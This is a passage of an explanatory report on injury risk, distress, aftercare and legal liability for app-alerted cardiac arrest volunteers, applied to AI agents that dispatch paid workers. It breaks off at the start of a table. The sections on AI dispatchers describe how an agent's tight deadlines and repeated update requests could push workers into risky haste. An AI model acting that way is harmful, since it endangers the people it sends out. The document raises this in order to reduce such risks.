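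The best figures come from the Capital Region of Denmark. Andelius, Malta Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Physical Injury for Dispatched Citizen Responders to Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, examined 9,574 accepted alerts from September 2017 to May 2020, including some that the volunteer later cancelled. Ninety minutes after each alert, the volunteer received a text message with a link to a survey. In 7,334 cases (77%), they answered the question about injuries:

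- **26 reported an injury.** In 25 cases it was minor and needed no treatment. The other volunteer broke an ankle while running to the patient.
- **24 had been at risk but escaped unhurt.** Few gave details, but those who did mostly described unsafe behaviour in traffic, such as crossing a road against a stop sign.

That is one injury for every 280 answers. About 1,050 of those who answered had not tried to reach the patient, so the injury rate per trip was slightly higher, roughly one in 250.

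Police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff gave 10% of the answers but had seven of the 26 injuries. Andelius and colleagues think this may be due to chance, since the app chooses people by location, not profession. Seven injuries are too few to justify changing whom an operator alerts.

A more serious weakness is that the survey asked only about injuries on the way to the patient. It could easily have missed a volunteer who strained their back moving the patient, was bitten by the family's dog or crashed on the way home. For a paid visit to a stranger's home, those risks may matter more than the risks of the journey there.

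### Volunteers who didn't answer

A volunteer in hospital may not fill in a survey, and a dead one can't. When the HeartRunner trial began in May 2019, the researchers therefore started trying to trace everyone. Over the next year volunteers accepted 2,472 alerts, and in 442 cases they had not answered the survey even after a reminder the next day. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They sent another text message about a week after the alert, and 105 volunteers replied. Most of these (83%) had arrived after the ambulance, so they may simply have had little to report.
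2. They checked whether the app had sent a new position within seven days of the alert. It had in 265 cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the volunteer was still active.
3. They texted, phoned or emailed the rest, and reached 47.

They never reached 23 people, and the published figures leave two more unaccounted for. None of those who replied reported an injury, but one had been at risk.

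This is reassuring, but a phone can still send its position after its owner has been hurt. Only 152 of the 442 silent volunteers told the researchers what had happened to them. If two of the 23 missing people had been seriously injured, the study's total would have been three serious injuries instead of one.

The researchers also did less to trace people before May 2019. *Immediate psychological impact on citizen responders dispatched through a mobile application* (Kragh, Andelius and colleagues, 2021) reports that volunteers accepted 7,102 alerts in that period and answered the survey after 5,804. In the other 1,300 or so cases, the volunteer got a reminder but no further check. Still, the researchers heard about the broken ankle from four sources, including social media and the volunteer's colleagues, so they would probably have heard about a death or a bad crash too.

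### What the data can rule out

One serious injury in 7,334 answers doesn't mean that the true rate is one in 7,334, because the researchers may have been lucky. A confidence limit shows how high the true rate could be. If the rate is *r*, then *n* responses lead to *nr* injuries on average, and the chances of seeing very few are:

- no injuries: e^(−*nr*)
- at most one injury: e^(−*nr*) × (1 + *nr*)

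The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which a result this low would happen only 2.5% of the time. This gives *nr* = 5.57 for one event and *nr* = 3.69 for no events.

| Outcome | Events | Responses that count | Highest rate that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 26 | 7,334 | 1 in 190 |
| Serious injury | 1 | 7,334 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Death | 0 | 2,449 | 1 in 660 |

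The limit for deaths is higher than the one for serious injuries because it is based on fewer people. Only living volunteers could answer a survey, so the 7,334 answers can't show how many died. The limit for deaths is therefore based only on the 2,449 people the researchers traced in the year they tried to trace everyone.

The true risk of death is surely far below one in 660 per accepted alert. Danish volunteers accepted 62,711 alerts nationwide by the end of 2022, according to Kragh, Gregers and colleagues (2023) in *Follow-up on volunteer responders dispatched for out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*. At that rate, about 95 volunteers would have died, and the organisers would almost certainly have noticed.

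But the risk to volunteers has to be very low for a responder app to do more good than harm. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of when to send volunteers, that alerts save one life for every 200 cardiac arrests. In Denmark, about six volunteers accept each time the app activates, and about three in five suspected arrests are real. The app would then save one life for every 1,900 accepted alerts, and it would cause more deaths than it prevented if volunteers died more often than that.

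An operator would have to trace volunteers after 369,000 accepted alerts and find no deaths to show directly that fewer than one in 100,000 die. That is about six times as many alerts as Danish volunteers accepted in their first five years. Operators therefore need to pool their records and, where the law allows it, check them against police, hospital and death registers. These checks can also find deaths that nobody connected with an alert.

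### Safety results from the trials

HeartRunner's researchers reported no safety concerns, but the European Society of Cardiology's summary does not include an injury count. The full results should add a lot to this evidence, because the trial's registration, as copied on the website Syfrah, included a plan to assess physical and psychological risks to the volunteers.

Even full results would leave the volunteers' risk of death uncertain. About half of the 2,060 suspected arrests led to alerts. If six or seven volunteers accepted each time, the trial covered perhaps 6,000 to 7,000 responses. Even if no volunteer died, the upper limit on the risk would still be between one in 1,600 and one in 1,900 per response.

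Other trials provide less information about volunteers' safety. A summary of the 2015 Stockholm trial on PulsePoint's website reports no major adverse events but doesn't explain how the researchers looked for them. For the PulsePoint trial in British Columbia and Ohio, Brooks and colleagues planned to measure three safety outcomes: how fast ambulances arrived, how long crews stayed at the scene and whether bystanders got in their way. None of these concerned harm to volunteers. A future trial could easily add a question about injuries.

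### Distress after an alert

Severe distress is more common than serious injury but still unusual. In the Danish survey by Kragh and colleagues, 67 of 5,395 volunteers (1.2%) said they were severely affected, 5.5% said they were moderately affected, and 69% said they were not affected at all. PulsePoint's *Responder Mental Health* gives similar figures for the United States. Of 1,450 responses up to February 2026, 1.0% reported severe distress, 3.4% reported moderate distress, and 41% said the experience had a positive effect.

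The Danish average includes many people who did little. Only 12% of the volunteers gave CPR, and severe distress was more common among those who did:

| Group | Severely affected | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Arrived before the ambulance | 2.8% | 0.7% of those who arrived after it |
| Gave CPR | 2.7% | 1.0% of those who didn't |
| Under 30 | 2.0% | 0.9% of older volunteers |
| Women | 1.8% | 0.7% of men |
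| Had never taken a first aid course | 3.8% | 1.2% of those with a recent course |

The last row is weak evidence, because the 3.8% is two people out of 53. The comparisons also don't separate the factors. People who arrive first are more likely to give CPR, for example, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Even so, an operator that gets better at sending volunteers ahead of the ambulance should expect more of them to need support.

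Most of these volunteers answered within a day, so the survey measured their first reaction. Two smaller studies covered the following weeks.

*Association of Psychological Distress, Contextual Factors, and Individual Differences Among Citizen Responders* (Ries, Kragh and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 102 Danish volunteers who had helped at a cardiac arrest, on average 26 days earlier. None had severe stress and 14% had moderate stress. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 12. Volunteers who worked in healthcare or the emergency services had fewer of these symptoms than others, although the abstract states the opposite. The researchers left out anyone who had already been debriefed, and those people were probably among the most distressed.

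In Freiburg, Ganter and colleagues asked volunteers ten screening questions about symptoms such as nightmares and numbness. Four or more "yes" answers meant that a person might be at risk of a mental health problem. One of 190 volunteers reached this threshold after a week, and none of 132 did after four weeks. With samples this small, the true share could be as high as about 3% at either point.

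Only 59% of the volunteers completed the survey after a week, and 41% after four weeks. Avoiding reminders of an event is a symptom of post-traumatic stress, so the most distressed people may be the least likely to open a survey about it. If 5% of the volunteers who didn't respond after a week were above the threshold, the overall share would be 2.4% instead of 0.5%.

Milder reactions were more common, with 27 of the 190 reporting at least one symptom. The most common symptom was sudden images of the mission, which nine people had. Volunteers were more likely to report a symptom if the patient needed CPR or was already dead, or if they had felt unsure what to do. Those who trained regularly in CPR were less likely to report one. This is a good reason to offer refresher courses, though confident people may also be more willing to attend them.

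People who come across a cardiac arrest by chance seem to do much worse than volunteers. In the interview study *One out of three bystanders of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*, about one in three showed signs of unhealthy psychological processing some weeks later. Among those who saw a stranger collapse, more than one in five did. The study used a different measure, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But some gap would make sense, because bystanders have had no chance to prepare, while volunteers have chosen this work and usually know what they will find.

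In that study, bystanders who started CPR were less likely to have such reactions, the reverse of the Danish pattern. This may be because bystanders who do nothing can keep wondering whether they could have saved the patient. Danish volunteers who gave no CPR had usually arrived after the ambulance and seen little.

An agent might hire a worker to find out why an elderly man isn't answering his phone. That worker is in some ways more like a bystander than a volunteer, because they may have no medical training and expect to find only that his phone battery is flat. If the man is dead, the experience may well affect them more than it would a volunteer who had set off expecting a cardiac arrest.

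### Aftercare

A trained nurse calls three groups of Danish volunteers, according to a 2023 article by Kragh and colleagues: those who report in the survey that the event affected them "very much", those whose patient was under 18, and those who ask to talk. The nurse calls the first group within 48 hours of their report.

The nurse first lets the volunteer describe what happened in their own words, then asks more specific questions, such as how it felt to give CPR and whether they have been able to eat and sleep since. Volunteers often worry that they harmed the patient, which is one reason the caller should be a health professional with practical experience. A nurse who thinks a volunteer needs more help asks them to see their family doctor, who can refer them to a psychologist.

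From 2019 to 2022, 535 volunteers had such a conversation, according to the article's results, though the abstract gives 535 as the number who were offered one. That is roughly one for every hundred accepted alerts, so even an operator with a small budget can afford it. Few volunteers seem to need further treatment. Of 55 volunteers debriefed up to the end of 2019, the team thought one was at risk of post-traumatic stress and advised that person to seek professional help.

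It isn't clear how much the calls help. Kragh and colleagues note that research has not found that debriefing prevents post-traumatic stress disorder, and that making people relive the event may distress those who weren't distressed before. The nurse should therefore offer a conversation and accept it if the person declines.

The operator should offer support without waiting to be asked, because many people won't ask. In Freiburg, only one responder requested a debriefing through the app during the study, although most knew that they could. Of the 190 responders surveyed, 93 had found a mission burdensome at some point, and 68 of those 93 had not asked for help. Many had talked to family, friends or other responders, which may have been enough. Volunteers also need an easy way to ask, however, since 23% of those who had a conversation in Denmark had contacted the programme themselves.

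PulsePoint relies on local agencies to provide support. If a responder reports moderate or severe distress in its survey, its software immediately emails the agency's mental health contact. But it sends nothing if the agency hasn't named a contact or the responder hasn't shared an email address in the survey, so a responder can report distress and never hear from anyone. An operator should name a contact before it first alerts a responder, and keep a way to reach each responder that doesn't depend on the survey.

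### Why an AI dispatcher can't assume the same rates

Responder apps keep their volunteers fairly safe partly by not sending them to violent or otherwise dangerous scenes. Volunteers are also sent rarely and over short distances. Three-quarters of the Danish volunteers in the injury study had responded only once, and half of the trips began within about 520 metres of the patient. None of these conditions will hold for an agent that can send anyone anywhere at any time.

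App-dispatched couriers are in some ways a better comparison. Software offers them one trip after another, and they typically earn more by completing more deliveries, so a small risk per trip adds up quickly. At the Danish rates, a courier who makes 20 deliveries a day on 230 days a year, or 4,600 trips, would have about 16 minor injuries a year and a serious one every 19 months.

This example isn't a forecast for couriers, who know their routes and may hurry less on each trip than someone running to a cardiac arrest, but who also travel farther, often by bicycle or scooter in heavy traffic. An operator should compare injuries per trip or per hour and include people who have stopped working, so that the figures count a courier who breaks a leg and leaves the job.

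Pay can also encourage people to take risks. A courier who gets $5 per delivery and takes 20 minutes for each one earns $15 an hour. Running red lights to save two minutes per trip would raise this by 11%, to $16.67. The Danish volunteers took risks in traffic even though nobody paid them, so the operator of a dispatching agent should expect at least as much haste from people who lose money by being late.

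An agent can create this pressure without anyone intending it. If a map service estimates that a journey will take 40 minutes and the agent sets the deadline to match, any delay makes the worker choose between speeding and losing the fee. Repeated requests for updates add to the pressure and may lead a cyclist to look at a phone in traffic.

The operator can remove much of the incentive to hurry:

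- It should pay for the time a task takes, including time lost because the worker waited or turned back for safety.
- The agent should base deadlines on a slow journey and extend them automatically when traffic is bad.
- It should not rank workers by speed or offer bonuses for early arrival.
- It should hold back routine messages until the worker has stopped moving.

When an AI agent sends people to a real emergency, it should tell them to obey traffic rules even though speed matters. Andelius and colleagues recommend reminding volunteers about their own safety when they accept an alert. Such a reminder is easy to add, but someone who thinks a life is at stake may ignore it.

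### A monitoring procedure

Danish volunteers hear from the operator whether or not they report a problem. On a marketplace, the agent may contact a worker only to ask for proof that the task is done, and an injured worker who sends no photo can look like one who didn't bother to turn up. The operator of a dispatching agent should copy the Danish follow-up and fill its gaps:

| When | What to do | Whom to contact |
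|---|---|---|
| About 90 minutes after the task ends or is cancelled | Ask about injuries, near misses, threats, pressure to hurry and distress, and offer a call | Everyone who accepted, including those who turned back |
| The next day | Send a reminder, then phone | Everyone who hasn't answered |
| Within 48 hours | Have a trained person call | Anyone who reports severe distress, found a dead or badly injured person, or asks to talk |
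| After a week | Phone again, then try the emergency contact the worker gave at sign-up | Everyone still missing |
| After four weeks | Ask about sleep, unwanted memories and lasting injuries | Everyone who was at a distressing scene or got hurt |

The injury question should cover the journey there, the time at the scene and the way home. If a worker goes silent after entering a private home, the operator should phone at once, without waiting for the survey.

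An answer must never affect pay or future work, or people will hide their injuries. A photo, a payment or a change in the phone's location shouldn't count as an answer. At sign-up, the operator should ask people for permission to contact them if they later delete their accounts, since they may do so because of a bad experience. Danish data protection law prevented the researchers from following up with volunteers who had deleted their accounts.

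An agent can send the surveys and track who hasn't answered, but a person should read every report of harm. The British pilot *RescQ™*, which offers support to bystanders after a cardiac arrest, has a set procedure for passing on concerns such as self-harm or risk to others. Even a simple follow-up call needs such a procedure, because the caller may be the first to learn that someone is in danger.

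The operator also has to decide in advance what would make it stop. After any death, life-threatening injury or serious assault, it should immediately pause all tasks of that kind until someone independent has investigated. For other serious injuries, meaning those that need medical treatment, it can choose the highest rate it would accept and pause when the count is too high to be bad luck. These limits suit urgent tasks for which it accepts one serious injury in 5,000, a little above the rate observed in Denmark:

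| Tasks so far | Serious injuries expected | Pause when the count reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 |

If the true rate is one serious injury in 5,000 tasks, the chance of reaching the limit in any given row is below 2%. If the rate is ten times as high, the operator has about a 60% chance of noticing this within 1,000 tasks and a 99% chance within 5,000. Parcel deliveries and other routine errands don't justify that much risk. If the operator accepts only one serious injury in 50,000 errands, a single injury of that kind in the first 1,000 is enough reason to pause.

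Distress needs to be handled differently, because some of it is unavoidable when people go to emergencies. At the Danish rate, 1,000 responses would lead to about 12 reports of severe distress. If there are 20 or more, the operator should review which tasks cause the distress and whether workers know what they may find.

These limits work only if nearly everyone is traced. If ten people are untraced after 1,000 tasks, the two injuries that should cause a pause could easily be among them. The operator should therefore publish the number of untraced people alongside the number of injuries, and should not expand to more tasks or places while injuries among the untraced could push the count over the limit.

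## Who answers when a volunteer scheme goes wrong

In most places, volunteers who give CPR after an alert run little risk of losing a lawsuit. Ambulance services run more risk, because they can owe a patient a legal duty once they accept an emergency call. The organisations that supply the apps exclude nearly all liability in their terms.

Much of this law comes from older cases about bystanders, police officers and ambulance crews. No court seems to have decided a claim over the conduct of a volunteer alerted by an app, so the law is largely untested. According to NSW Ambulance's *Your safety is a priority*, written for volunteers in New South Wales, Australia, GoodSAM volunteers have responded to three million alerts worldwide and nobody has made a liability claim against them. The three million may include alerts on which nobody acted. But even if only 6% led to an arrival, as in New Zealand's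 records, volunteers made about 180,000 visits without a liability claim against them. This record does not cover claims against ambulance services or claims by volunteers who got hurt.

Most lawsuits of this kind would be for negligence. According to *Emergency Medical Services Liability & Staffing Shortages* (McKay, 2025), a memo for Montana's legislature, the person suing has to prove that the defendant had a legal duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that led to damages. The duty is usually to take reasonable care not to harm someone, which is called a duty of care. The basic requirements are similar in England and Australia, but the details differ a lot.

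### Volunteers who decline or don't arrive

In England, Australia and California, people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. One exception is Australia's Northern Territory, where someone who callously fails to help a person in mortal danger can go to prison for seven years, according to *The GoodSAM app* (2023), a guide for health workers by the law firm Barry Nilsson.

Registering with an app probably doesn't create a duty to respond. Michael Eburn, an Australian legal academic, argued this on his blog, Australian Emergency Law (2014), when GoodSAM was new. People who register make no promise to any particular patient, and someone who declines an alert leaves the patient no worse off. Eburn thinks that even a volunteer who accepts and never arrives is unlikely to be liable, partly because it would be hard to prove they would have made a difference.

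That last point is weaker where the app stops alerting people once somebody accepts, as it does in New Zealand. A volunteer who accepts and then changes their mind without telling the app may keep away someone else who would have come. An operator can reduce this risk by alerting the next person if the first volunteer's phone doesn't start moving.

Health professionals have less freedom to refuse. In NSW, a doctor who without good reason refuses an urgent request to attend a patient can face professional discipline. In a 1996 Australian case, *Woods v Lowns*, a court held a doctor liable for not going to a patient after someone asked for help at his practice. Eburn distinguishes this from an app alert, which isn't aimed at one doctor. On-duty paramedics and police are a harder case, but he thinks they could probably meet any duty by reporting the call.

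He sees a bigger practical risk in the app's records, which may show who ignored an alert. A grieving family could use them to complain about a nurse or start a hopeless lawsuit that would still be unpleasant to defend. Operators need these records to improve their alerts, but they should restrict who can see the names.

### What Good Samaritan laws cover

A Good Samaritan law shields people who give emergency help in good faith from some liability. It usually applies only to people who help without pay, and it has other limits that depend on the place:

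| Place | Whom it protects | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| NSW | Anyone who helps in good faith without expecting a reward | No protection if alcohol or recreational drugs significantly impair the helper |
| South Australia | Anyone who helps in good faith without expecting payment | The same limit on impairment, and no protection for recklessness or for claims under compulsory motor insurance |
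| Queensland | People on duty for listed organisations, and doctors and nurses | Most ordinary volunteers fall outside it |
| California | Anyone who helps at the scene in good faith and without pay | No protection for gross negligence or for wilful or wanton misconduct |
| Montana | Anyone who helps at the scene in good faith and without pay | The same as in California |

California's standard instructions for juries, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 450B. Good Samaritan* (2025), show how much protection such a law can give. The volunteer first has to prove that they helped at the scene of an emergency, in good faith and without pay. The patient then has to prove three things:

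1. The volunteer was grossly negligent, meaning that they took no care at all or departed extremely from what a careful person would do, or their misconduct was wilful or wanton.
2. This added to the risk, or led the patient to rely on the volunteer's protection.
3. The added risk or the reliance was a substantial factor in the harm.

A volunteer who does chest compressions slightly too fast would almost certainly win.

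Queensland is the main gap in Australia's legal protection for volunteers. In Australian Emergency Law's *The GoodSAM App and good Samaritan laws in Queensland* (2023), Eburn answers a reader who reported that the state's ambulance service was holding off on GoodSAM because of this gap. The reader suggested admitting only members of the listed organisations, such as the State Emergency Service, but Eburn replies that this would work only if the organisation treated its members as on duty from the moment they accepted an alert. A volunteer without special protection still isn't automatically liable, because the patient would have to prove negligence.

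England relies mostly on ordinary negligence law. According to Peyer and Heywood's *Walking on Thin Ice*, a volunteer there mainly has to avoid creating a new danger or making the patient worse, and courts judge volunteers leniently. Acts of Parliament from 2006 and 2015 also let courts consider the benefit to society of what the volunteer was doing, although most commentators think these Acts add little. Peyer and Heywood argue that people overestimate the legal risk and may therefore not help. If so, an operator can do more good by explaining the law clearly at sign-up than by asking for a new law.

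Good Samaritan laws protect volunteers much less when accidents happen on the way to an emergency. Volunteers have to obey ordinary traffic rules, and GoodSAM's *Code of conduct* for Victoria and South Australia makes them liable for damage to other people's property. This matters because most of the near misses Danish volunteers described happened in traffic.

### Does an alerted volunteer still count as a bystander?

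These laws were mostly meant for people who happen to be nearby when someone collapses. A GoodSAM volunteer registers in advance and comes because an ambulance service sent an alert, so a patient's lawyer could argue that the volunteer is part of the service.

Eburn rejects this argument in a later post on Australian Emergency Law. He argues that the ambulance service tells volunteers about an emergency but doesn't send them, and that they remain free to stay at home. He compares an alert to hearing someone in a shop shout for help. Volunteers whom a fire or rescue service formally dispatches are in a different position. Medical Protection, a British organisation that helps health professionals defend against claims, also treats a GoodSAM response as a Good Samaritan act if the volunteer follows the code of conduct. GoodSAM tells its members the same, but warns them not to assume that registration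 or a Good Samaritan law guarantees protection.

Eburn's view is probably right for a simple alert, but it is less certain where an operator controls more of what volunteers do. Freiburg's system gives each person a specific job, and its operator supplies their equipment. A court could reasonably see these volunteers as more like part of a service than like shoppers who heard a shout, although the distinction may not matter under German law.

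An operator can strengthen volunteers' legal position by making it easy to decline and by not paying them. The NSW code bans payments and gifts, and describes the ban as an important part of volunteers' legal protection. In Montana, ambulance volunteers can be reimbursed and keep their protection if the amount stays below $3,000 a year or a quarter of their income, whichever is greater. Laws like these will usually not cover a worker who takes a paid errand from an AI agent.

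In most of Australia, the statutory protection also covers registered health practitioners, but professional qualifications can raise the standard of care. Peyer and Heywood explain that English courts expect a professional who acts to show the skill of an ordinary member of that profession, but don't hold amateurs to that standard. NSW expects only chest compressions and defibrillation from its volunteer doctors and paramedics. Those who want to do more should first consider whether they have suitable equipment and insurance. Eburn, in *Registered paramedics, insurance and first aid*, argues that paramedics don't need professional insurance to give first aid off duty, because requiring it would discourage the help that Good Samaritan laws are meant to encourage.

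GoodSAM volunteers in NSW need no formal training, and there were about 13,500 of them in April 2026, according to NSW Health's *100 lives saved as NSW Ambulance GoodSAM volunteers answer the call* (2026). They introduce themselves as GoodSAM responders, and Eburn worries on Australian Emergency Law that people at the scene will assume they are trained and step aside. He doubts that this changes the legal position, but it could still harm the patient if the person who steps aside was better at CPR. Untrained volunteers could address this by saying they are untrained and asking whether anyone present has done CPR before.

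### Entering a home

Volunteers often have to enter private homes. Someone who calls an ambulance probably agrees to let the crew in, but may not have agreed to let in a volunteer they don't know. They can also change their mind and refuse entry, even to paramedics.

Eburn thinks an alerted volunteer will rarely be trespassing, because the law allows people to enter property when necessary to save a life. Australia's High Court confirmed this in 2008. For the details, Eburn relies on a 1988 New Zealand case, in which the judge required the person entering to believe, in good faith and on objectively reasonable grounds, that entry was necessary to save a life or to prevent or relieve serious physical harm.

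An alert from the ambulance service would usually provide reasonable grounds, even if it turned out to be a false alarm. Those grounds become much weaker if a healthy resident opens the door and says nobody has called. Eburn advises volunteers to be very sure that someone needs them before going in, and not to force their way past anyone who objects.

Under GoodSAM's codes for several New Zealand services, volunteers should identify themselves and ask permission before entering a private home whenever possible. The call handler can make this easier by telling the caller that a volunteer may arrive and asking whether they agree to let one in. If the caller says no, the handler should cancel the alert.

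### The duty to take care during a rescue

A person or organisation with no duty to help may acquire one by starting to help. The Supreme Court of California explained this rule in *Williams v. State of California* (1983). People who undertake a rescue must take reasonable care. If they don't, they are liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm or if someone is harmed because of relying on the rescue.

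Della Williams was a car passenger when part of a truck's brake drum came through the windscreen and hit her in the face. She sued the state because highway patrol officers had not identified witnesses or pursued the truck, which left her with no one else to sue. The court found that the officers owed her no duty on the facts she alleged, because they had not made her injury worse, promised to collect evidence for her or stopped her from collecting it herself. But it let her amend her complaint, because the lower court had decided the case on other grounds.

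Two older Californian cases that the court discussed show when police are liable for failing to protect someone. In *Mann*, officers parked behind two stalled cars with their lights flashing, called a tow truck and then left without warning. Minutes later, a passing car hit one of the stalled cars and injured people nearby. The officers had a duty of care because they had made the motorists feel safe and then removed the protection. In *Hartzler*, a woman pleaded with the police for help 45 minutes before she was killed, and they failed to respond. The police were not liable because they had not led her to rely on them.

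By this reasoning, a Californian ambulance service that alerts volunteers as well as sending an ambulance takes on little extra risk. What it tells the caller may matter more. Suppose a call handler says a volunteer will arrive with a defibrillator in two minutes, so the patient's son stops looking for the one in the lobby. If the volunteer never comes, the family could argue that they relied on a promise. Call handlers should therefore say they have alerted volunteers but can't be sure anyone will come.

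### A late ambulance in London

In the leading case, *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that an ambulance service can owe a patient a duty of care as soon as it accepts a call.

At 16:25 on 16 February 1991, a doctor at the home of a woman with severe asthma asked the London Ambulance Service to take her to hospital immediately. Her husband rang again at 16:38, and the service told him the ambulance would be another seven or eight minutes. At 16:54 the service told the doctor it would be a couple of minutes. The ambulance took 34 minutes to travel 6.5 miles and arrived at 17:05. The woman stopped breathing before she could get proper treatment. One of the crew falsely recorded the arrival time as 16:47.

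The trial judge found that the ambulance should have arrived at least 14 minutes sooner, and that this would very probably have prevented the respiratory arrest. He awarded the woman £362,377. The ambulance service appealed, arguing that it owed her no duty to arrive promptly, and lost. The doctor testified that she would probably have asked the husband to drive his wife to hospital if she had known how long the wait would be, but the false assurances led her to keep waiting for the ambulance.

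The ambulance service had compared itself to a volunteer, whose only duty is generally not to make things worse. The court rejected the comparison because ambulance crews are paid from public money to provide a health service. It also distinguished them from fire brigades, which under an earlier English ruling are not liable even if they get lost on the way to a fire. So in England, a volunteer and an ambulance service may owe the same patient very different duties.

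### A wrong address in Montana

Proving a mistake doesn't always win a case. Shortly after midnight on 3 April 1998, Janice Christofferson called 911 in Great Falls, Montana, because her husband Ron had stopped breathing after an asthma attack. She gave her address as 1909 2nd Street South, but a dispatcher sent the ambulance to 1909 2nd Avenue South. A police officer reached the house after seven minutes and helped her give CPR. The ambulance took about 12.5 minutes, and Ron died two and a half days later.

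The city admitted negligence, but the jury decided that sending the ambulance to the wrong address had not been a substantial factor in his death. The state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Christofferson v. City of Great Falls* (2003). Janice did not learn the reason for the delay until months later. The dispatcher who supervised the shift had not reported the error or saved the recording of the call. The trial judge excluded most of the evidence about this, and the higher court agreed that it was irrelevant to the cause of death.

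If a call handler forgot to alert volunteers to a cardiac arrest, it would be even harder to prove that the mistake caused the patient's death. Suppose that 14 in 100 patients survive without an alert and that alerts save two more, roughly the most that fits the results of HeartRunner. Of the 86 who die without an alert, only two would have been saved by one. A family could therefore show only about a 2% chance that the mistake caused the death, far too little to win an ordinary negligence claim.

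This makes lawsuits a poor way to find errors in volunteer schemes. A service could miss thousands of alerts and never lose a case. It should review missed alerts itself, tell families about serious mistakes, and preserve recordings and automatic location logs before anyone can lose or alter them.

### Protection for public bodies

Public bodies sometimes have protection that a private company lacks, but its form varies:

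- **California** gives public employees immunity for decisions that involve discretion. The *Williams* ruling requires courts to ask first whether there was a duty at all, because without a duty nobody needs immunity.
- **Montana** has no general immunity statute, but under its "public duty doctrine" officials owe their duty to the public as a whole and usually not to any one person. McKay explains that this protection can end once an ambulance service accepts a dispatch to a particular patient, starts treatment or leads the patient to rely on it. Private ambulance companies face ordinary negligence claims from the start.
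- **England** gives ambulance services no blanket immunity. In *Kent*, however, the court suggested that judges may be unsuited to deciding whether a service should have had more ambulances or crews. The ruling applied to an ambulance that was available and had no competing call.

English law's distinction between choosing a policy and carrying it out would probably matter for responder apps too. A judge may be reluctant to rule that a service should alert 15 volunteers instead of six, but would find it much easier to criticise a call handler who knows that a patient's son has a knife and doesn't cancel the alert.

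That second kind of mistake may also make the service liable to the volunteer. Eburn gives the example of a house that the dispatch computer marks as dangerous, so that paramedics wait for the police. He thinks the service could be negligent if it sends a volunteer there without passing on the warning. NSW Ambulance makes a negligence claim easier by telling volunteers that it excludes any case with a risk to their safety. No service can guarantee this. In Berlin, for example, responders broke off some missions because of danger.

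### What the app providers exclude

The American charity behind PulsePoint accepts almost no responsibility towards its users. Under PulsePoint's *End User License Agreement*, they use the app at their "sole risk". As far as the law allows, the agreement also frees PulsePoint and its customers, which include fire departments, from liability for personal injury. Total damages can't exceed $50, except where the law requires more for a personal injury.

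The agreement also describes location data as suitable only for basic navigation, and not for situations where an error could lead to death or injury. That restriction is odd for an app meant to guide people to cardiac arrests. It may help PulsePoint in court, but volunteers can't follow it when they use the app to reach an emergency.

GoodSAM passes much of the responsibility to the organisations that use its software. Under GoodSAM's *Terms and conditions* (2026), each organisation must set a suitable limit on how many people to alert and how far away they can be. GoodSAM accepts no responsibility for an organisation's decisions about whom to deploy, or for what its volunteers do. This is reasonable when the ambulance service chose the alert radius. It is less clear who should pay for a software fault, such as the one that sent New Zealand volunteers alerts for places more than 20 km away.

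The ambulance services in turn distance themselves from the volunteers. The code that Hato Hone St John updated in June 2026 states that volunteers are not its employees, agents or representatives. Such a statement helps the service, but a court would probably also look at how much control the service has over the volunteers in practice. Eburn expects this question to come up if a volunteer steals from a patient, because the family might try to make the ambulance service pay.

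Together, these rules could leave an injured patient with nobody to claim against. The volunteer has Good Samaritan protection, the service denies that the volunteer works for it, and the app provider blames the service's settings. But patients never agreed to the app's terms, so a disclaimer that binds volunteers won't necessarily defeat a patient's claim. The patient might be able to use product liability law, depending on how the country treats software.

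### Compensation for injured volunteers

A volunteer who breaks an ankle usually needs money for treatment and lost wages, whether or not anybody was negligent. Insurance can provide this without a lawsuit, but schemes differ in what they offer:

| Scheme | If the volunteer gets hurt | If a patient claims against the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Region of Lifesavers, Germany | Statutory accident insurance generally pays | The association provides liability insurance that pays after any other policy |
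| NSW Ambulance | Its personal accident and injury insurance covers volunteers | Its medical indemnity insurance covers volunteers, who also have Good Samaritan protection |
| GoodSAM in Victoria and South Australia | The code denies responsibility for injury and illness | Volunteers rely on Good Samaritan laws and any insurance of their own |
| PulsePoint, United States | The terms exclude liability as far as the law allows | Protection depends on state law |

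Germany and NSW offer volunteers the most protection. The German details come from Ganter and colleagues. Before NSW Ambulance announced its insurance, Eburn thought volunteers there might qualify for workers' compensation, because state law treats some people who do unpaid ambulance work in cooperation with the health service as employees. Elsewhere in Australia, he wrote, compensation would depend on the volunteer's agreement with the service, local legislation or proof of negligence.

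He calls the NSW insurance very generous and points out that if a passer-by and an alerted volunteer both hurt their backs giving CPR to the same patient, only the volunteer may get compensation. That is unfair to the passer-by, but it should be fixed by protecting passers-by too rather than by giving volunteers less.

The NSW promise also appears to conflict with the state's GoodSAM code, which denies responsibility for any injury or illness related to the programme. Both can be true, since an insurer may pay even when the ambulance service is not at fault. But an injured volunteer who reads only the code may never make a claim.

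Good insurance should be affordable because serious injuries are rare. Danish volunteers reported one serious injury in 7,334 survey answers. If such an injury cost $100,000 on average, that would come to about $14 per response, not counting minor injuries or the insurer's own costs. An operator should buy this insurance before sending its first alert and tell volunteers plainly whether the policy covers the journey, the trip home and psychological harm.

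## Who answers when an AI agent sends someone wrongly

No court can make an AI agent pay damages or go to prison, so anyone hurt by its mistake has to claim against a person or company behind it. The operator will usually be the easiest to hold liable, because it decided to let software send people out and could have checked the details first. But proving what went wrong may take records from several companies, and some of those records may never have been made.

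The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* states that AI systems have no recognised legal status and proposes giving agents legal duties without rights. That would help courts decide whether an agent had acted illegally, but it wouldn't compensate anyone who was injured. Punishing agents would also achieve little. Krook points out that a user who loses one instance of an agent can open a new chat, while a ban on the whole model would also affect copies that had done nothing wrong.

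### The parties behind the agent

Up to five parties may share responsibility. The developer trains the AI model, the operator builds it into an agent and deploys it, and the user gives the agent a goal. A marketplace connects the agent with a worker. One company can fill several of these roles, and someone who runs an agent at home for their own errands is both operator and user.

| Party | Strongest argument for liability | Strongest argument against |
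|---|---|---|
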